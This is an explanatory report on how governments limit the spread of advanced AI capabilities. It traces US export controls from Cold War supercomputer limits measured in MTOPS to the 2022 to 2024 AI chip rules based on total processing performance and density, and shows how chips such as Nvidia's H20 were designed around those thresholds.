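# Government controls on the spread of advanced AI capabilities, and how they rank systems

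## What it means to control the spread of AI capabilities

Governments control the spread of AI capabilities when they limit or delay access to the most capable AI systems. They restrict the specialised chips used to build and run AI models, rented computing power, the finished models, and the public's access to those models. The best-known measures are American and aimed mainly at China. They descend from the limits that the United States and its allies placed on exports of fast computers during the Cold War. No government can restrict everything, so each measure contains a rule for which systems to restrict first, and much of the dispute over these controls is about that rule.

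Diffusion is the spread of a capability from those who first have it to other companies, countries and individuals. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places it in a chain of events. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it dangerously, and this causes a first harm and then wider damage. In the paper's example, a criminal gets a new model, uses it to write fraudulent emails, breaks into a company's systems and sells what is there. A government could forbid the model's development or help the company resist the emails. A diffusion control acts between those two points by limiting who gets the model.

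(A limit on chip sales fits the chain awkwardly, since it hinders a foreign company from developing a model of its own. It still counts as a diffusion control, because the capability already exists somewhere and the limit slows its arrival elsewhere.)

### The export licence

The oldest tool is the export licence, a government's permission for a particular sale or transfer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of these licences. It writes and enforces the rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both commercial and military applications. The underlying law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike earlier export statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

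Most ordinary consumer goods can be exported without a licence. Whether an export, including a gift, needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it (BIS 2020). The exporter looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number and one or more reasons for control. The exporter then checks a chart of countries and must apply for a licence if there is an X in the box for that reason and that country, as BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing Requirements* explains. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one buyer but not for another. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which let anyone who meets stated conditions export without applying.

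The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover more than physical goods. According to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*, they apply to "commodities, software, and technology", so a licence requirement can in principle apply to a file. Whether anyone can enforce that requirement depends on the route the file takes.

### The routes

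Licensing suits chips better than the other routes by which AI capabilities spread. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and people with the skill to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, because data and algorithms are intangible and can be copied at almost no cost. A large cluster of chips fills a building and uses a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can find it. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, and officials can count those that have shipped. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so those companies and their home governments can restrict the supply. Besides requiring licences, a government may set a quota, which caps the total computing power that buyers in one country may import.

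A company that cannot buy chips may rent them in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet, so that only data crosses a border on its behalf. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providers of computing capacity fall outside the regulations because they ship nothing to the user. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) released a rule that brings the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. It is an end-use rule, meaning that the licence requirement depends on what the recipient will do with the item. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China,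 Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Enforcement now depends on the data-centre operator, who knows the customers.

Controls can also apply to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A developer can guard its weights or decline to publish them. A government can require a licence to send them abroad, or a pre-release review, which is an official examination of a model before its developer offers it to the public. Once the weights are on the internet, neither the developer nor the government can do much to control their spread. Weights shared with a limited group can also end up there.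 Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta gave its Llama model to researchers on request, and a week later it was on the open internet.

Most people who use a leading model never have a copy of its weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send requests to it, so the developer can filter requests, close accounts, or practise staged release, which means opening the model to a small group and giving more people access over time. Governments control this kind of access through the developer, by reviewing a model before release or by ordering the company to restrict who may use it.

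Hosted access also lets developers imitate a model through distillation, which means collecting a strong model's answers and training a weaker model on them. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is not illegal, and it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do or remove the need for advanced chips, but American security agencies treat it as a serious leak. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused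 Chinese companies of practising it on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique. Licensing has no obvious role here, and the agencies leave the remedies to American developers, advising them to detect suspicious customers, degrade the answers those customers get and share what they learn with one another.

The last way capabilities spread is through people and papers. American law treats some conversations as exports. BIS's *Learn & Support* defines a "deemed export" as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which may need a licence. But the regulations don't cover certain published material or certain information from fundamental research. Published ideas become available to everyone at once, and ideas can matter as much as hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who invented the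 transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and computing power as others already had.

### Floors and priority rules

On any of these routes, a government must decide which systems to restrict. A capability floor is the level of performance at or above which a control applies. A priority rule determines which systems, buyers or destinations the control restricts first. Capability is hard to observe directly, so officials usually rely on a measurable proxy, such as chip speed or training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26.

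The choice of proxy changes the outcome, as an invented example shows. Of the five models, only Elm is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download it. The hacking test score is the share of computer break-in tasks that each model completes. The general score is an average over many ordinary tasks, and the last column is that average minus Elm's score of 68.

| Model | Training compute | Hacking test | General score | Margin over Elm |
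|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5 × 10^26 | 35% | 71 | +3 |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 80 | +12 |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 | 20% | 75 | +7 |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^25 | 70% | 66 | −2 |
| Elm (open-weight) | 1.2 × 10^26 | 45% | 68 | 0 |

Ranked by training compute from highest to lowest, the systems are Alder, Birch, Elm, Cedar and Dogwood, and a floor of 10^26 operations covers the first three. On the hacking test the order is Dogwood, Birch, Elm, Alder, Cedar, and a floor of 50% covers the first two. By margin over the best open-weight model it is Birch, Cedar, Alder, Elm, Dogwood, and a floor of five points above Elm covers the first two.

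Only Birch falls under all three. Dogwood is the most dangerous hacking tool of the five but ranks last on the other two lists, perhaps because its developer spent a modest budget almost entirely on security tasks. Alder was the most expensive to train, but a buyer who can't get it loses only three points by downloading Elm instead. The compute floor also covers Elm, but it has no effect there because Elm's weights are already public.

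The margin depends on what the government measures. If officials had computed it from the hacking test, they would have subtracted Elm's 45 from every result and ranked the systems in the same order as the test alone. The subtraction would, however, tie the floor to Elm, so that it moves when a better open-weight model appears.

Floors can be absolute or relative. An absolute floor stays at a stated number, while a relative floor moves with either the best system in existence or the best one freely available. If somebody publishes an open-weight model with a general score of 77 next year, the five-point floor rises from 73 to 82, and Birch and Cedar are no longer controlled, although neither model has changed. This is sensible for a government that wants to deny a rival an advantage, because the advantage has gone. It does not help a government that worries about what the models can do in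 anyone's hands.

A fixed computing threshold can cover more and more models over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected forward the 2017 to 2023 trends in the growth of AI computing power and in how developers divided it among models. In April 2025, about two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 operations. They forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. When they counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the median stayed at 14 to 16 a year. These counts may well be low, because the projection uses a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold ends up covering small firms and one day perhaps individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable.

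### Four questions

A control's value depends on whether its proxy tracks the capability, whether anyone can control the item at all, whether an equivalent is available elsewhere, and who bears the burden.

Training compute is a rough proxy for capability. It works because of *scaling laws*, the observed regularities that link a model's inputs to its performance. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the proxy simple and clean but imprecise. Much of the imprecision comes from the computing power a model uses after training, while it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how a model below a compute threshold might match those above it by working longer on each problem, although the gains from many such methods level off. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model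 that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons at length. None of the training-compute rules surveyed in that paper imposes any duty on the computing done after training.

Governments could instead test for the dangerous skill itself, which is closer to what they care about, but test results also depend on how much computing power the model is allowed to use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting capability as a curve over the computing power allowed, rather than as a single score. Dogwood, which scored 70%, might score 40% with less computing power, and then it would not be on the list.

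Of the items governments try to control, chips are the easiest and ideas the hardest. Chips may become harder to control, though, because smugglers move them without records and developers are learning to train one model across many scattered sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists this kind of training among the possible drivers of proliferation.

Foreign availability is how easily a restricted buyer can get an equivalent product from another supplier. When it is high, refusing to sell hurts only the seller. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) reports the argument that American limits on commercial satellite exports helped rival space industries grow. He judged at the end of 2024 that Chinese firms could not make enough advanced chips even for China, so a country refused by Washington had few other suppliers. He warned that this might not last.

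American companies lose sales because of these controls. Countries on friendly but uncertain terms with Washington, such as India or the United Arab Emirates, lose access to products they see as central to their economies, and may cooperate less in return. Controls also harm ordinary users. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a filter that blocks questions about virology to hinder a bioterrorist but also hinders students and scientists.

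For emerging technologies, the US statute published on govinfo requires officials to consider foreign development of the technology, how controls affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls limit its spread. These considerations do not include the burden on friendly countries.

### Delay

Even a good control rarely denies a capability permanently. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, by 3 to 60 times a year according to estimates Barnett cites. If export limits hold a buyer to a tenth of the chips it needs, but it has access to the same improvements as everyone else, it can reach the original capability without more chips in about two years at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long a given control will delay a capability.

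Some advocates of strict control accept that it only delays the spread of a capability. Winter-Levy describes a long line of American security officials and analysts who consider the lead time reason enough for controls. Others object that exclusion pushes buyers to build their own supply, which would shorten the delay from the next control. The value of a delay depends largely on how a government uses it. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to prepare for the capability's arrival, for instance by helping companies and public services defend themselves against attacks that a newly available model would make easier.

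## Export limits on fast computers, 1949 to 2006

Western governments restricted computer exports long before anyone trained a large AI model. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's military. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the Commerce Department, describes how the computer rules grew out of this effort.

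Until the mid-1980s, the controls had almost no capability floor, so an American company needed approval for nearly every computer it sold to a communist government. Approval depended on the politics of the day. The Ford administration let Control Data sell large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while Carter and Reagan cancelled such sales. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a fast Western computer during the Cold War.

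Personal computers ended this approach. Manufacturers in many countries sold millions of them through so many dealers that nobody could track the machines. In January 1985 the Commerce Department let companies export early models, including the IBM PC-XT, without restriction. From then on, officials had to distinguish ordinary computers from supercomputers.

### From a list of machines to a number

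By then Japanese firms had started making supercomputers, so the United States could no longer control the supply on its own. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control exports jointly. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, adding new ones that exceeded 100 megaflops (100 million operations per second on numbers with fractional parts). They did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to suspect that licensing decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese rivals faced looser controls.

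In 1988 Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer. The Commerce Department first proposed 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, but in 1991 the United States and Japan settled on 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure CoCom had adopted in 1990. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware alone, without running a program. They took the number of operations of each type the processors could carry out per second and adjusted it for the length in bits of the numbers involved and, to a lesser extent, for how fast data moved inside the machine. (Today's American chip limits also combine speed with bit length.) The same formula could rate a desktop or a supercomputer, but it gave a theoretical peak, which was only a proxy for speed on real tasks.

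Sales above 195 MTOPS needed security safeguards, which could mean software that recorded what the computer ran or round-the-clock surveillance of the machine. Britain and France faced light conditions, South Korea needed a safeguards plan, and countries such as Iran could generally expect a refusal.

By 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, twice the level that had defined a supercomputer seven years earlier, according to *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). The report came from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office.

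### The method of Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart

Goodman and colleagues wanted a floor that officials could derive and defend, because earlier floors had come from long bargaining with little data. They began with three premises: some problems of great military importance require a fast computer, some hostile country has the scientists and forces to use the results, and the computers have features that let governments control them. The policy is unjustified if either of the first two is false, and it cannot work if the third is false. These premises set two bounds, and a defensible floor must lie between them.

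The lower bound is the speed up to which export controls are ineffective. It is set by the fastest Western computer that nobody can effectively track or the fastest computer already available in countries of concern, such as China, Russia and India, whichever is faster. A computer is harder to track if it is small and cheap, if the maker sells thousands of them through dealers, and if the owner can speed it up by adding processor boards. The researchers acknowledged that the difficulty of tracking is a matter of degree, since people disagree about how much effort control is worth. They also allowed up to two years for a new product's market to mature. They estimated the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

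The upper bound comes from military applications. For each one, the researchers asked the people who did the work for the smallest computer on which they could do it usefully, and looked up that computer's rating. "Usefully" often meant "in time", since a broken code may be worthless after a day and a missile warning after a few seconds. They asked for the smallest adequate machine because engineers tend to move to faster ones whenever they can, even if the task doesn't require it. The design calculations for the F-22 fighter, for example, could run on machines below the supercomputer class, so withholding supercomputers would not stop another country from doing similar work. For a problem of fixed size, the minimum also tends to fall over time as algorithms improve.

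The interviews and a Defense Department database showed one group of research and design applications starting at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. A second group consisted of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, and started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

On these estimates, any floor between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was defensible in mid-1995, because governments could still control computers in that range and every application in both groups needed a faster one. By 1997, governments would be unable to control computers up to 7,500 MTOPS. They could then no longer withhold the least demanding of the design applications, and a floor meant to withhold the second group would have to lie between 7,500 and 10,000. Once the uncontrollable level passed 16,000, it would be above the starting points of both groups, and a floor would make sense only if officials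 could name a more demanding application that still mattered.

Where officials set the floor within the window depends on what they value. If they want to control everything they can, they will set it at the lower bound. Setting it just under the speed needed for the least demanding application frees more trade and gives up nothing known to matter. Goodman and colleagues also described a compromise that accepts some loss of security, in which officials raise the floor above the speeds at which many computers sell but keep it below the speeds at which many military applications begin. Whichever option they chose, officials would have to redo the estimates at least every twelve months.

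GAO's auditors wrote that the study gave no empirical basis for saying where control broke down. It suggested, for instance, that counting units becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand, and it never estimated what control would cost. The auditors also objected that it covered only American military applications, although the government had asked what countries of concern could do with such machines. The principal author replied that the government did not collect enough data to say. The lack of empirical evidence weakens the study's numbers but not its method. The limit to American applications means that nobody had tested whether a hostile country could use the machines.

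A later Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, filled part of the gap by comparing how much fast computers would help different countries' nuclear weapons programmes. It found that they would help China's most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998, because the tests had given them data to work with. A country building its first, simple bomb needed only personal computers. The minimum speed an application needs therefore depends on what the buyer already knows, so no single figure per application is right for every buyer.

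The successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), applied the method again and concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. There were many military applications, but it had become hard to find any that were vital, likely to interest a hostile country, and severely held back without a computer that governments could still control.

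### Four tiers and a rising floor

In January 1996 the Clinton administration, relying heavily on the Stanford work, sorted countries into four tiers. The 28 countries in tier 1, mainly Western European countries and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Latin America, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The rules ranked destinations and buyers as well as machines, and the United States returned to that approach in January 2025 with its tiers for AI chips.

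The floor of 7,000 is close to the level that Goodman and colleagues expected to be uncontrollable by 1997. Officials could not explain the military floor of 2,000 to GAO, because Goodman's study had already found that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

American exports of fast computers rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, though the two counts use slightly different minimum speeds. Exporters now had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese customer was civilian, and in 21 months they sent China 77 machines without individual licences. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million. Congress had already passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government of planned sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and requiring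 the President to justify each new increase in that threshold.

The table shows the main increases that followed. Dates and figures up to 1994 come from Goodman and colleagues, and those for 1996 to 2002 come from GAO. The last row is the Commerce Department's 2006 floor in its new measure.

| Date | Floor | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 megaflops | New computers under the US–Japan arrangement |
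| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers, with safeguards by country |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Supercomputers, with safeguards by country |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Tier 3 |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
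| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Tier 3 |

From 1996 to 2002 the floor for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. In 2000 the administration set it at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected computers with eight ordinary microprocessors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The increase announced in January 2002, which GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined, was made in anticipation of machines with up to 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, according to IT World Canada.

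In effect this was a relative floor that officials moved by hand. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) records that a sub-panel of experts had called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete that year and favoured some form of indexing. The administration now followed the lower bound of Goodman's method and paid much less attention to the upper one. The 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old floor of 20,000 and the new one. The President's report of August 2000 discussed 22, and did not assess what it would mean if Russia or China could run them.

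Even the higher floor did not cover the cheapest way to get a fast computer, which was to link machines that could each be far below the floor into a cluster. By May 1999 engineers had linked readily available machines into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the floor that the administration set the next year. A research centre in India had its own cluster. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, added that a cluster is easier to build than to run, because without a vendor's software the staff must schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Even so, GAO concluded that the controls could not keep fast computing from countries of concern.

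### The quarrel over availability

Computer makers argued that the limits cost them sales and protected nobody. A 1987 report by the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the whole export control system cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes the industry's other main claim, that buyers would get comparable machines from someone else.

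GAO found little support for that claim in 1998. Japanese, German and British firms made fast computers, but their governments had similar controls. China's own machines seemed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS, India's about 2,000 and Russia's less. The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that the important question was whether anyone could control the product at all. The two disagreed partly because GAO was looking at foreign suppliers, while the Commerce Department was worried about American machines leaking through dealers and resale, which neither had measured.

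India's experience gave each side some evidence. In 1986 India got a Cray X-MP for its weather bureau, under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Because of the price and the conditions, Indian institutes built their own computers from commercially available processors, many of them American. By 1995 customers had installed more than 30 of the resulting Param machines in India and five other countries. The restrictions had encouraged a new supplier, but in 1998 GAO still considered its machines limited.

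The Defense Department listed fast computing among the technologies critical to American military superiority, yet it defended the 1996 changes. Others feared that China would use supercomputers to design warheads small enough to fit several on one missile. In 2000 GAO asked for an expert panel on alternatives and a study of military countermeasures. The Commerce and Defense departments declined, saying they already had reviews under way, but gave GAO no documents to show it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 restrictions.

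### A new measure in 2006

By 2000 officials and industry agreed that MTOPS had failed as a measure. It depended too much on a processor's clock rate and left out the time spent fetching data from memory and passing it between processors. A 1997 meeting of experts had found that real performance differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two. MTOPS limits also stopped separating advanced computers from ordinary ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 new desktop computers rated 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 floor for China.

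The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body that took CoCom's place in 1996, adopted a measure in teraflops (trillions of operations per second), and the Commerce Department followed in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the operations per clock cycle (*n*) by the clock frequency (*f*) and by a weight (*w*), then adds up the results:

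APP = Σ *w* × *f* × *n*

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, as classic supercomputers did, and 0.3 for all others. A floor of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed 2.5 teraflops on ordinary processors but only about 0.83 on vector ones. The weights were more lenient on mass-market processors, which were the hardest to control. GAO was still dissatisfied with the reasoning, and the title of its June 2006 letter, as listed by LegiStorm, says the President's justification did not fully meet the 1998 law.

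### The Export Control Reform Act of 2018

The computer limits rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repeatedly debated renewing. In 2018 it passed the Export Control Reform Act instead. Cremean (2025), a law student, explains in *AI Export Controls* that Congress drafted the 2018 act broadly, with China and new technologies in mind. The act lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational" technologies by listing them. Catch-all rules also let the department restrict unlisted items based on who will use them or how. The act also covers some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Cremean expects courts to defer to the department's decisions.

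In exchange, the act requires officials to weigh economic effects. Two of the considerations for emerging technologies described earlier, foreign development and the control's effectiveness, correspond to Goodman's lower bound. A third, harm to American development, resembles his compromise between sales and security. None of these considerations requires officials to state the minimum performance a military use needs.

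Cremean applies these considerations to AI and argues for narrow rules. She expects hardware controls to bring limited benefits and many software controls to be ineffective. In the act's first six years, the department was slow to add AI to its list, and it mainly controlled hardware.

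## Chips ranked by performance, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States used its powers under the 2018 act to limit exports of AI chips to China, and it set the threshold differently from the one for computers. In the 1990s officials raised the computer limit whenever ordinary machines caught up with it, so buyers in China could usually get computers a few years behind the best. Three weeks before the new rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that approach in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He described it as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced logic and memory chips he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

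Sullivan argued that a few technologies, including computing, speed up progress in everything else, and that the United States faced a competitor willing to spend almost without limit to overtake it. The 2022 sanctions on Russia had also persuaded him that export controls could wear down an opponent's army over time. The NZ Herald reported that China's technical progress and the fear of an invasion of Taiwan added to the momentum for controls. Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a short list of technologies.

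The rising floors of the 1990s had kept the gap roughly constant. Under a fixed floor, the gap widens with each new generation of chips, provided the restricted buyer can't get them elsewhere. But ordinary products eventually reach a fixed floor, as personal computers had by 1998.

### The military case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the limits and the reasons for them. The bureau stated that China was using advanced computing to plan military operations faster, to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and to monitor its citizens. Chinese weapons designers were also using it for calculations on nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. For example, China's National University of Defense Technology had built two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, with American processors, and American officials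 believed the machines were being used for nuclear weapons work.

Goodman and colleagues would have asked for the smallest computer that could usefully do each of these jobs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no such figure for any of them. One commenter on the rule objected that most Chinese weapons use older, Chinese-made chips, which the limits would barely affect. BIS replied in 2023 that this might be true of certain weapons, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did need advanced chips. This reply gives a reason to have a limit, but not a reason to set it at any particular level. BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the rating of Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip on sale since 2020. This suggests that officials based the number on the best products available rather than on military needs.

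Unlike the 1996 rules, this rule applied the same performance threshold to every buyer in China, civilian or military. By 2022 China had an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between commercial research and the defence industry, and BIS no longer expected exporters to distinguish between civilian and military buyers. It would presume that it should deny most licence applications.

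BIS consulted its technical advisory committees but issued the limits as an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials have considered public comments. According to BIS, most of its older rules had also taken effect without a published proposal. For the chip-making equipment in the same package, BIS explicitly declined to use the act's procedure for emerging technologies, which requires notice and comment, because it considered the matter urgent. It later said that six months' warning would have let Chinese firms stockpile equipment and parts.

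### Speed and connection, October 2022

Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more across all its connections, counting both directions. BIS gave the example that a chip meets the speed condition with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Exporters used the highest speed claimed in the manufacturer's brochures.

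BIS included the connection test because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which split the work and constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, fast processors sit idle. BIS wanted to stop China from assembling such systems, and a fast chip with slow links seemed less useful for that.

Another provision dealt with the weakness that clusters had exposed in the 1990s. It required a licence for many lesser items if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. The package also covered foreign chips made with certain American technology or software. This mattered because Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI work, has them made in Taiwan.

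Nvidia responded by slowing the links between its chips while keeping their computing speed. Its A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it adapted the much faster H100, whose links carry 900 gigabytes per second, into the H800 for China, which kept the H100's speed on the calculations that matter for AI but had links of 400. The A800 and H800 were legal because the limit applied only to chips that met both the speed and link conditions.

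A slower link slows training, but engineers can reduce the slowdown by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that chips the original controls narrowly missed could train AI models nearly as well as the chips they covered.

### Speed and density, October 2023

Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the joint test. BIS dropped the connection speed from the definition of a controlled chip, although one of its replies to commenters in the same document still states that the parameter remains. It also tidied up the speed measure, because companies had complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning. The result is total processing performance (TPP):

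TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the figure by adding cheap, older silicon. BIS added the measure because buyers could otherwise replace one big chip with several small ones. If a company split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same density as the original, so the density test would still cover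 it.

The two measures together define these bands for chips intended for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
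| 2,400 to 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Free under this entry |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Free under this entry |
| Below 1,600 | Any | Free under this entry |

Under the notice procedure, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review a proposed sale and may block it. The exception doesn't cover sales for military use. The rules still don't cover very small chips, because no band includes chips with a TPP below 1,600. If Nvidia split the H100 into ten parts, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and need no licence, although customers would have to connect ten chips to replace one.

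Nvidia lists the H100 at about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, more than three times the level that requires a licence. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Nvidia lists the H20, which it designed for China after the new rule, at 74 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16, or 2,368. The H20 has the same area, which gives a density of 2.9.

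The H20 scores 32 points below 2,400, where one notice band begins. The band below that covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is lower. Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's but limited its speed to 15% of the H100's. A chip with the H20's speed and an area of less than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded 3.2 and required at least a notice, so Nvidia benefited from using more silicon than the speed needed.

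| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it let China do AI work, she would control it the next day. Her department nonetheless did not control the H20 during the rest of the Biden administration. In 2025, the United States blocked exports of the chip to China and then allowed them again.

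Consumer products ran into a common problem with fixed thresholds. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300, so a seller would have had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers, with a TPP just under 4,800.

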